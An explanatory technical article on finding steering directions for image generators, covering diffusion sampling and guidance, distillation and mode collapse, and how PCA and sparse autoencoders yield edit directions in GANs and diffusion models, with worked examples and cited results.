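# Steering image generators with directions from PCA, sparse autoencoders and gradients

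## How image generators work and what a steering direction is

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, usually together with a written prompt, into a picture. Along the way it computes many internal representations, which are vectors (long lists of numbers) or grids of vectors. A steering direction is a fixed vector that a user adds to one of these representations to change the picture in one recognisable way, such as turning a head or giving a cat's fur tiger stripes. The older way to find such a vector requires labelled pictures, such as photographs sorted into smiling and not smiling. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a generator's own internal vectors yield usable directions without labelled pictures, and later work has applied the idea to text-to-image systems.

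### From noise to a picture

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes pictures from random vectors, and the discriminator tries to tell those pictures from real ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this training "notoriously unstable". Once trained, the generator turns a random vector z into an image in a single pass. StyleGAN, a GAN known for its portraits, first converts z into another vector, w, and feeds w to every layer, so a change to w can alter anything from the pose to the hair colour.

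A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Its training runs the other way and adds noise to clean images. Engineers usually compress each image first with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers and restores it, because the smaller grid saves computation, as *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains. If z_0 is the compressed clean image, the noisy version at noise level t is

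z_t = α_t z_0 + σ_t ε

where ε is a grid of random numbers from a normal distribution. As t rises, the weight α_t falls from 1 to 0 and σ_t climbs from 0 to 1. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, use the common schedule in which α_t² + σ_t² = 1, so that an image with weight 0.6 carries noise with weight 0.8.

The denoiser is the network that receives z_t, the noise level and the prompt c, and estimates the noise, ε_θ(z_t, t, c). Training reduces the squared error of this estimate. Once the noise has an estimate, z_0 is the only unknown left in the noising formula, and solving for it gives an estimate of the clean image in one step:

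ẑ_0 = (z_t − σ_t ε_θ(z_t, t, c)) / α_t

The estimate ẑ_0 approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced z_t (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026, *ELROND*). When z_t is very noisy, a great many images could have, and their average is blurry. The sampler therefore takes only a small step towards ẑ_0. It mixes ẑ_0 with the estimated noise again at a slightly lower noise level s, z_s = α_s ẑ_0 + σ_s ε_θ, and runs the denoiser on the result. Generating an image takes about 20 to 100 such steps.

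The one-step estimate lets you inspect an unfinished run. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) gave the open model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) the prompt "Image of dog and cat sitting on sofa" and got a picture with only a dog. The estimate from an intermediate step contained a cat's face, which the later steps removed. The estimate also connects the prompt to the picture in a single pass of the network, so you can calculate how a small change in the prompt's representation would shift the expected image without running every step. Gradient decomposition depends on this calculation.

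Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux follow a straight path from image to noise, z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε, and their networks predict the velocity v = ε − z_0 instead of the noise. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding estimate of the clean image as z_t − t v, which is equivalent to the noise-based estimate with α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t.

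### How the prompt enters

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, the text embedding. SDXL joins the outputs of two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which gives 2,048 numbers per token. Flux, from Black Forest Labs, combines a CLIP encoder with the language model T5 and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each vector also reflects the words around its token, so editing the vector for "dog" can change other things in the scene.

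Two designs of denoiser are common. SDXL has a U-Net, which shrinks the image grid along a down-sampling path, passes it through a bottleneck and enlarges it again. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) count 11 transformer blocks in this U-Net that take in the prompt. In each block, every image position exchanges information with the other positions (self-attention) and takes in information from the text embedding (cross-attention). Flux is a diffusion transformer, which processes the image positions at one resolution through a long row of similar layers. In both designs, a layer produces one activation vector per position. The blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, produce a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers each. The Flux layer they studied produces a grid of 64 by 64 positions with 3,072 numbers each.

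Most systems strengthen the influence of the prompt with classifier-free guidance. During training the prompt goes missing at random, as *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes, so a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step the system runs the network both ways and extrapolates from the promptless estimate (written ∅) through the prompted one:

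ε_guided = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + g (ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅))

A guidance scale g of 1 gives the ordinary prompted estimate. A larger g overshoots it, which makes the pictures match the prompt better but vary less. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and a benchmark of detailed prompts. With one picture per prompt, a scale of 7 scored best. When they drew several pictures and kept the best, a scale of 3.5 soon scored higher than 7, and with enough draws even a scale of 1 did, because the extra pictures at scale 7 differed little from the earlier ones.

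Pfrommer and colleagues propose a mathematical explanation for this loss. In their simplified model, the prompted images form several clusters around a common centre, and the promptless images form a single broad cloud. Guidance above 1 pushes each cluster further from the centre, which exaggerates its features. It also crowds the results towards the image that the sampler reaches when it starts from a grid of zeros. They found both effects in large pretrained image models too, and they could calculate a limit to the crowding.

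### Why one prompt gives many pictures

The same prompt can fit many pictures. "An image of an elf" could mean a Christmas helper or a tall immortal in armour. The model has a distribution of images for the prompt, and the starting noise determines which one it generates. Tang and colleagues point out that, with a deterministic sampler, every difference between two pictures of the same prompt comes from this noise. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) traces runs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in which the first steps settle the composition, the coarse shapes and the identity of the objects, while later steps mostly refine texture, colour and contours.

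Four automatic measures recur in work on variety and on steering:

- CLIP score: the similarity between CLIP's embedding of an image and its embedding of a text. Higher is better, since the image fits the text more closely.
- LPIPS: a distance between two images, which an image-recognition network's internal activations supply. Lower is better when an edit should leave the rest of the picture alone; higher is better when the aim is variety.
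- DreamSim: a distance between two images from a model that learned from human judgements of similarity. The average over many pictures of one prompt measures variety, and there higher is better.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance): a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images. Lower is better, since the generated set is closer to the reference set.

An FID score is meaningful only relative to its reference set. Gandikota and Bau compare generated images with COCO photographs, whereas Skierś and colleagues compare a fast model's images with those of the slower model it is based on.

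### Distillation and mode collapse

Image generators are slow when they need dozens of passes through a large network. Distillation trains a student model to produce in one or a few steps what its teacher produces in many. Lai and colleagues explain that the aim is to reduce the number of steps, not the size of the network. In Gandikota and Bau's tests, SDXL took 50 steps and 9.22 seconds per image, while its distilled version, SDXL-DMD, took 4 steps and 0.64 seconds. Their CLIP scores were similar (31.83 and 31.69), so the student followed prompts about as well. However, its images were less varied. Over five prompts with 100 images each, the average DreamSim distance was 0.337 for SDXL and 0.264 for SDXL-DMD.

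Researchers call this loss mode collapse. The term is familiar from GANs, which are generally more prone to it than diffusion models, according to *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026). In distilled models, the term means specifically that the model still draws realistic pictures of many different things, but for any single prompt it returns nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this from the failure to cover a whole dataset.

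The training objective affects how severe the collapse is. Distribution matching methods penalise the student for making pictures to which the teacher assigns low probability, but not for omitting pictures that the teacher would make, so the student can do well on the objective with a narrow range of pictures. Consistency methods instead require the student to reach the same end point from different places along the teacher's path. Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks. With one picture per prompt, every student scored higher than its teacher, but the teacher overtook it in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of pictures grew. Only LCM-SDXL, which uses a consistency objective, stayed ahead on all four benchmarks. That is one model, though, and Sana-Sprint, which combines consistency and adversarial objectives, fell behind.

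The student seems to keep the ability to produce varied pictures. Tang and colleagues used the teacher for the part of the process that the student covers in its first step, then ran the student's other three steps unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this raised a diversity score (one minus the average similarity between pictures of the same prompt, using features from the vision model DINOv3) from 0.214 to 0.312, above the full teacher's 0.269. Gandikota and Bau had earlier obtained much the same result with SDXL. If the later steps can still turn different starts into different pictures, then an outside change, such as a steering direction, may also be able to alter the picture.

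### Adding a direction

Steering is one addition. Let h be an internal representation, d a direction of the same length and λ the steering strength:

h' = h + λd

The rest of the network then runs on h' as usual. A larger λ makes the change stronger, and a negative λ reverses its direction.

Surkov and colleagues found a direction in SDXL Turbo that they describe as "tiger texture", and it also works in SDXL. They painted a mask over the picture, in one case covering a cat except for its ears. Only at positions under the mask, they added the vector to h, the update that a transformer block contributes at one image position. Steering at every denoising step heavily disturbed the original picture, and starting later preserved more of it.

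Classifier-free guidance complicates the addition because the network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger vector to both runs, no stripes appeared, even at double strength. The guidance formula accounts for this. Suppose the vector shifts the noise estimate by the same amount δ in either run. Adding it to both runs leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the guided estimate moves by only δ. Adding it only to the prompted run moves the guided estimate by gδ, where g is the guidance scale. Adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the promptless run moves the guided estimate by (2g − 1)δ. At a guidance scale of 7, these shifts are δ, 7δ and 13δ. Surkov and colleagues found that the last arrangement worked best.

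The effect of a direction can depend on where it is added. In a StyleGAN model of faces, Härkönen and colleagues found a direction in w that turned the head and also changed the apparent gender. When they applied it to only the first three layers, it turned the head with little other change. Skierś and colleagues add their directions to the text embedding of a single word, such as "monster", with a strength of 40 for most words and 60 for "person". These strengths do not carry over to other representations, because the vectors differ in size.

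Methods that find directions without labels differ in which vectors they collect, how they decompose those vectors into directions, and where they add the directions. Most decompose the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which the vectors vary most, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

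| Work | Vectors collected | Decomposition | Place of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Härkönen and colleagues, on StyleGAN | w vectors of many random images | PCA | w, at all layers or a chosen range |
| Surkov and colleagues | block updates in SDXL Turbo over 1.5 million prompts | SAE | the same block's update, at chosen image positions |
| Skierś and colleagues | gradients between images of one prompt | PCA or SAE | the text embedding of one word |

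PCA and SAEs can find only what varies among the vectors they are given, so the results depend on which vectors are collected. Activations from 1.5 million prompts vary in subject, style and setting all at once. The text embedding of a single prompt stays the same however much the resulting pictures differ, so Skierś and colleagues collect gradients instead.

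## How PCA and sparse autoencoders find directions in a set of vectors

PCA and a sparse autoencoder usually find different directions in the same set of vectors. Neither method labels its directions, so someone has to look at steered images to find out what each direction does.

### Principal component analysis

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, introduces PCA with an example of three cameras recording a ball on a spring. Each camera records two coordinates, so every moment gives six numbers, although the ball only moves along one line. PCA recovers that line from the six-number records without any information about where the cameras stood.

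Take N vectors x_1 to x_N, each with D numbers. The calculation starts with centring, which subtracts the average vector x̄ from every vector so that the cloud of points lies around zero. The next step is the covariance matrix, a table of D by D numbers:

C = (1/N) Σ (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix C are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. For any direction v of length 1, the variance of the points along v is vᵀCv. An eigenvector of C is a vector that C scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which equals the variance along it. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis* that the variance is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of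 greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

A component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and gives all nine measurements the same sign, so it represents overall size. The second explains 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, so it represents shape. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 70% of the variance, though Jolliffe and Cadima call that cut-off subjective. Skierś and colleagues instead set a threshold for the share each component explains. For SDXL's text embeddings, the threshold is about 0.12%, or 2.5 times what each component would explain if the variance were equal along all 2,048 axes.

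The sign of a PCA component is arbitrary, because −v is an eigenvector whenever v is, so you have to try a positive steering strength to see whether it makes the teeth larger or smaller. PCA also makes its components perpendicular to each other, even if the underlying factors in the data are not. Shlens compares this to exploring a town by driving down its longest road and then turning only onto roads that cross it at right angles, which works badly if the streets are laid out differently. Finally, PCA ranks components by how much the data varies along them, so if backgrounds vary more than facial expressions in a set of pictures, the early components will tend to describe backgrounds.

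### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. Its design rests on two assumptions that *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) states for language models: an activation is a weighted sum of vectors that stand for individual features, and only a small number of features are active for any one input. In the TopK version, which both Surkov and colleagues and Skierś and colleagues use, the network computes

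z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The bias b_pre is a learned vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, so it can centre the data. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and multiplying it by the input after this subtraction gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the activation values z. The decoder multiplies each activation value by that feature's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the bias to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², over millions of vectors. Most recipes also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so that the activation value alone determines how strongly a feature contributes.

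Because of the limit k, an SAE can use only a few directions for each vector, so it does best when its directions match patterns that recur across many vectors. If it could use all D directions at once, it could copy any vector perfectly, and its features would mean nothing in particular.

The dictionary usually has more entries than each vector has numbers, and the ratio of the two is called the expansion factor. Surkov and colleagues use 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers, a factor of 4. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an SAE split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, a factor of about 8. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to each other, so some features must overlap. Sparsity makes the overlap tolerable because few features are active at once. Surkov and colleagues found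 that the SAE reproduced more of the variance when they increased either k or the expansion factor.

Older SAEs enforce sparsity with a penalty. As Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder uses a ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, and the loss includes an L1 term, β times the sum of the activation values. The penalty also weakens the features that should be active. Suppose a vector is s times one decoder direction, and that feature has activation value z. The loss is then (s − z)² + βz, which is lowest at z = s − β/2. The activation value is therefore too small by β/2, and it is zero if s is less than β/2. TopK avoids this shrinkage because it needs no penalty.

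*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids shrinking the scores in another way. Its JumpReLU function returns zero below a threshold, learned separately for each feature, and leaves the score unchanged above it. Training then penalises the number of active features directly. Because that number changes in jumps, its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training, so the method uses an approximate slope instead. On activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed better than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

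Even very large SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its computation. This error affects steering less, because steering adds a decoder direction to the original activation and so keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture.

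### Two attributes, worked through

Suppose a portrait generator represents a beard by the direction (1, 0) and a smile by the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Two portraits show only a beard, at strengths 1 and 3, so their vectors are (1, 0) and (3, 0). Two others show only a smile, at the same strengths, so their vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (1.8, 2.4).

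For PCA, the average is (1.6, 0.8), and subtracting it gives (−0.6, −0.8), (1.4, −0.8), (−1, 0) and (0.2, 1.6). The variance of the first coordinate is 0.84, the variance of the second is 0.96, and their covariance is −0.08:

C = [ 0.84, −0.08 ; −0.08, 0.96 ]

The eigenvalues e solve (0.84 − e)(0.96 − e) − 0.0064 = 0, which gives 1.0 and 0.8. The first component explains 1.0/1.8, or 56% of the variance, and the second explains 44%. The first points along (−1, 2), parallel to b − a = (−0.4, 0.8), so steering along it widens the smile and thins the beard. The second points along (2, 1), parallel to a + b = (1.6, 0.8), so steering along it strengthens both. Neither component changes one attribute alone, though a user might be happy with a slider from beard to smile.

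The right angle that PCA forces between components explains only part of this. If b were (0, 1), at right angles to a, the eigenvalues would be 2.5 and 0.5 and the components would still lie along b − a and a + b. None of these portraits has both a beard and a smile, so the two strengths are negatively correlated, whereas principal components are axes along which the data are uncorrelated. PCA would recover a and b if they were at right angles, varied independently and had unequal variances.

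Now take an SAE with two features, k = 1 and b_pre = 0, with a and b as both its encoder rows and its decoder directions:

| Vector | Score for a | Score for b | Active feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | a | 1 × a = (1, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.8 | a | 3 × a = (3, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | b | 1 × b = (0.6, 0.8) |
| (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8 | 3 | b | 3 × b = (1.8, 2.4) |

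The loss is zero. No other pair of directions achieves this under the same settings, because it requires every vector to lie on a ray from zero along one of the two decoder directions. Adding the decoder direction b now changes only the smile.

However, the directions an SAE finds depend on its settings. With k = 2, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reconstruct all four vectors, but (0, 1) matches neither attribute. With k = 1, four features and a bias of (1.2, 0.6), an SAE can reach zero loss with features along (1, 3), (−1, −3), (3, −1) and (−3, 1), none of which matches the beard or smile direction. Perfect reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the attributes a person would name.

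### Dead features, splitting and absorption

In a dictionary with thousands of features, some can be dead, meaning they never become active. Under TopK, a feature whose score is not among the k largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss does not update it and it can stay inactive permanently. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activation, and in some of their tests up to 90% of the dictionary was dead. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each row matches its own decoder direction, and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave. With both changes, 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

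Poor centring can also leave features dead. If the average vector is large compared with the variation around it, a feature's score depends mostly on how well its encoder row matches the average, and the same k features are selected for every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for random encoder rows, the share of dead features approaches 1 − k/F as this effect strengthens, where F is the number of features. With 8,192 features and k = 64, that share is 99.2%.

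The auxiliary loss does not always prevent dead features. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), they multiplied despite the loss when only about 15 features could be active at once. Dead features can also be common in an SAE with a low reconstruction loss. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 SAEs on two image generators, with L1, TopK and JumpReLU versions, and found that some reconstructed accurately even though their dictionaries were largely unused.

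In feature splitting, several narrow features replace one general feature as the dictionary grows. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words that start with a lowercase l and another for words that start with a capital L. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes SAEs with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting much of a problem, since the narrow features are easy to recognise. But steering an attribute may require a group of features, because each one produces only a narrow version of it.

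Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature should cover, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but stayed inactive on the word "short". A feature specific to "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction contained a small component of "starts with S". When they removed that component, the "short" feature stopped influencing the model's answer about the first letter.

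Sparsity constraints favor this arrangement. Let p be a general attribute and c a specific one that never occurs without it, both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with separate features needs two active features to represent p + c, and its L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature along p + c represents the same sum with an activation of √2, about 1.41. Under TopK, it also frees one of the k active features to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the sum of the two as a decoder direction. They then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not remove it.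 A user who steers with an absorbing feature adds the general attribute along with the specific one, an off-target change that the user would not expect from the feature's label.

### Data, repeatability and the length of the list

The SAE in the worked example needed only four vectors, whereas Surkov and colleagues collected 384 million per transformer block, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest SAE. Gao and colleagues also found that, on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.65, so doubling the dictionary takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. Skierś and colleagues used only 10,000 gradients per word, with a dictionary as long as the embedding (2,048 entries for SDXL). That is only about five gradients per feature, but their SAE directions still restored variety to a distilled model better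 than PCA directions from the same gradients.

PCA on the same vectors gives the same axes every time, apart from their signs, unless two eigenvalues are equal. SAE training can end in different local minima depending on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. They found that 42% of features were shared between SAEs with 32,768 features on the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The shared fraction was higher for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs, and lower for larger dictionaries. Many features found in only one SAE still had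 clear meanings, so any single run misses some usable features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, as expected, because the dictionary is smaller and the test compares only decoder directions. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in hardly any. Removing recurring features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many of the others, which tended to respond to fragments of words and punctuation. The unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, though their individual directions differed. It is therefore sensible to train several SAEs and prefer the features that recur.

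Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders that share the dictionary can reconstruct equally well while activating different features. Their remedy requires, among other things, that features which are active together lie nearly at right angles. They also point out that activation values cannot be negative in a standard SAE, so dictionaries often contain a direction and its opposite as two features, as in the four-feature solution to the portraits above. Their version allows negative activation values, which frees the duplicate entries.

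PCA ranks its components, so a user can try the first ten or twenty in a few minutes. SAE features have no inherent order, and swapping two of them doesn't change what the network computes. Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE for each of four blocks, which gave 20,480 features in total. Finding the one that adds tiger stripes takes a search method or a long manual search.

### The straight-line assumption

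Both methods assume that each attribute corresponds to a straight line in the space. In PCA the lines pass through the average vector, and in an SAE they start at the bias. Steering depends on the same assumption, since h + λd produces more of an attribute only if the attribute has the same direction for every picture and at every strength.

Shlens gives a case where this fails. The position of a person on a Ferris wheel depends only on the wheel's angle. PCA on the recorded positions returns a horizontal and a vertical axis with equal variance, and neither is the angle. An SAE with one active feature and its bias at the hub would cover the circle with many directions, like spokes. With eight evenly spaced spokes, the reconstruction error is up to 38% of the radius, and with a hundred it is up to about 3%. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs on real activations in the same way, as flat patches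 that approximate a curved surface. Each patch is accurate only near its own spot. Increasing the steering strength along one spoke moves the passenger straight out from the hub and off the wheel. Skierś and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that some attributes in language models have curved or multi-dimensional forms.

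## Principal components of a generator's internal codes and of its images

Some of the earliest label-free steering directions came from PCA on GANs. Researchers have since run PCA on the activations in the middle of a diffusion model's denoiser and on CLIP embeddings of a generator's images.

### StyleGAN's codes and BigGAN's activations

PCA can't rank directions in a GAN's input z, because the sampler draws every coordinate independently and with the same variance. StyleGAN's second vector, w, is more useful because the eight-layer network that computes it from z learns to stretch some directions and shrink others. Härkönen and colleagues sampled a million z vectors, computed the 512 numbers of w for each, and ran PCA on the w vectors. This took about two minutes on a fast desktop computer.

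In a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the first 100 components explained 85% of the variance and the first 200 explained 92.5%. Faces rebuilt from the first 100 components kept nearly all their overall appearance, and the other 412 components made only small adjustments to shape and tone. Across all the models examined, changes in viewpoint and layout came only from roughly the first 20 components. Later components changed the background, the object's appearance and fine details.

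GANSpace tested whether the ranking of components was meaningful by comparing images by eye, using a generator trained on cats. When the first eight coordinates were fixed and the other 504 randomised, the pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat and its background changed. Randomising the first eight and fixing the rest changed the pose and camera angle but kept the cat and background roughly constant. With eight random directions instead, randomising those eight changed almost nothing, and fixing them while randomising the rest preserved almost nothing.

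The components were also nearly independent. The mutual information between two components, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other, was at most 0.3 bits, while each component alone carried 6.9 to 8.7 bits. A user can therefore set several sliders at once, and the resulting w will usually resemble one that the model could have drawn by itself. A single slider can still change several attributes. The first component of the face model mostly changed apparent gender, but the second was the mixture of head rotation and gender described earlier.

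They fixed this by adding a direction only to the copies of w that go to certain layers, which gave the cleaner head rotation. Early layers mostly set pose and geometry, and late layers mostly set colour and texture. Another component changed lighting, age and hairstyle together. When it was added only to the layers after the first five, it changed the lighting with much less effect on age and hairstyle. The face model has 18 layers, which allow 171 different ranges of consecutive layers, so even the first 20 components give 3,420 candidates for someone to look at.

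The useful steering strength also depends on the component. Härkönen and colleagues measured strength in standard deviations. The first ten or so components worked well between −2 and 2, but faces became unrealistic beyond that range. A much later component, which made faces rounder, worked between −20 and 20. Its variance is small, so one standard deviation is a small step.

BigGAN, which draws objects from many classes, has no w. Härkönen and colleagues instead ran PCA on the activations y_j that BigGAN's first linear layer produced for many random inputs z_j. This gives directions in the space of activations, but they wanted to make the edit at the input, so they had to translate each direction back. For component v_k, the score of image j is x_j = v_kᵀ(y_j − μ), where μ is the average activation. They then looked for the input direction u_k that best predicts the inputs from the scores,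 by minimising

Σ ‖u_k x_j − z_j‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives u_k = Σ x_j z_j / Σ x_j². This is a weighted average of the inputs, with positive weights for images with high scores and negative weights for images with low scores. Parts of z unrelated to the component average out. Adding a multiple of u_k to z edits the image.

In the cases tested, BigGAN's components were the same for every class. One component zoomed in or out regardless of the object. Some later components had a consistent effect on the pixels but different meanings in different classes. For example, a component that made images bluer could suggest winter in one class and night in another.

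Many of the off-target changes seem to come from the training pictures. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and making it more of a family car moved it to woods or city streets. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Other directions worked only on some faces, which contradicts the assumption that a direction has the same effect on every picture. A "wrinkles" direction aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and a makeup direction had little or no effect on men's faces. The PCA directions gave edits similar to those from directions that earlier researchers had found using labels, but with slightly more entanglement. Härkönen and colleagues showed this with example images and gave no scores.

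### Decomposing the weights instead

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, dispensed with sampling. Their method, SeFa, uses the fact that the first step of a GAN is usually linear:

y = Az + b

Adding αn to the input z changes y by αAn, whatever z is. If An is close to zero, the edit does almost nothing, so the method looks for the directions n of length 1 that make ‖An‖² as large as possible. Since ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, this is the same problem as PCA with AᵀA in place of the covariance matrix, and the solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. In StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into the settings of a layer, and stacking the matrices of several layers gives directions for that group of layers. The calculation takes less than a second per model.

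Zhang and Schomaker (2022) argue in *OptGAN* that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, while GANSpace is PCA on the codes, and that the two give almost identical results with enough samples. For BigGAN's first layer, a short calculation supports this. If the coordinates of z are independent with variance 1, the covariance of y is AAᵀ. Take an eigenvector v_k of AAᵀ with eigenvalue e. With many samples, the regression above gives u_k = Aᵀv_k / e. Multiplying by AᵀA gives AᵀAu_k = Aᵀ(AAᵀv_k) / e = e u_k, so u_k is an eigenvector of AᵀA, as SeFa's directions are. (SeFa's code also rescales A, which changes the result somewhat.) The layer's linearity also explains why BigGAN's components did not depend on the class. BigGAN appends a class vector to z, so a fixed class adds the same constant vector to every sample's activations, and centring removes it.

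The equivalence does not hold for StyleGAN's w, whose coordinates have unequal variances. GANSpace finds the directions along which w varies most, while SeFa finds the directions that the next layer amplifies most, and in practice these differed. SeFa did modestly better in a comparison that its developers, Shen and Zhou, ran on a StyleGAN model of faces. When they moved images along directions for known attributes, an attribute predictor's scores changed by 0.38 for SeFa and 0.33 for GANSpace. Users compared 2,000 edits and preferred SeFa's in 59% of cases.

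They also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, which uses labelled images, on another face model. A higher score means that the direction changed its intended attribute more.

| Attribute | InterFaceGAN (with labels) | SeFa (without labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Glasses | 0.24 | 0.09 |

SeFa came close on pose and gender but found no separate direction for glasses. The direction listed for glasses is the gender direction, which also raised the age score by 0.46. Shen and Zhou attribute this to SeFa's objective, which rewards large changes, because glasses are not a large change.

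Most directions from the early layers also had no noticeable effect. Ten annotators examined the top 50 directions from each group of layers in five models. In the earliest layers, they found only 9 to 15 directions per model that caused an obvious change, and about as many that were meaningful. In the late layers, which control colour and similar properties, they found far more in most models.

Zhang and Schomaker replaced PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) to find directions that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. They applied ICA to the weights of DiverGAN, a GAN that generates images from text. The background still usually changed along with the target attribute, so they then adjusted the directions with an extra training loss to reduce this.

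### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no compact code like w. It starts from a grid of noise that is as large as the image it denoises and has the same variance in every direction. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas et al., 2023) studies the bottleneck of the U-Net, where the grid is smallest. Earlier work had shown that adding the same vector there changes different pictures in similar ways. The paper's main model generates faces without a prompt, and its bottleneck is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position, or 32,768 numbers at every denoising step.

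In one experiment with a diffusion model, researchers generated many faces and saved the bottleneck activation at every denoising step. They ran PCA separately for each step and built direction j by joining the j-th components from all the steps. To edit a face, they added the matching piece of the direction at each step. This method depends on the components lining up from one step to the next, which PCA does not guarantee, since their order can change and their signs are arbitrary. The edits were coherent, so the components seem to have lined up well enough for faces. Several directions had clear meanings, including pose, gender, age and smile.

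Haas and colleagues compared the two largest components with random directions of the same length. The components turned the head and changed the gender, while the random directions caused only minor changes at the same strength and quickly degraded the image at larger strengths. The length of the added vector therefore does not explain the effect.

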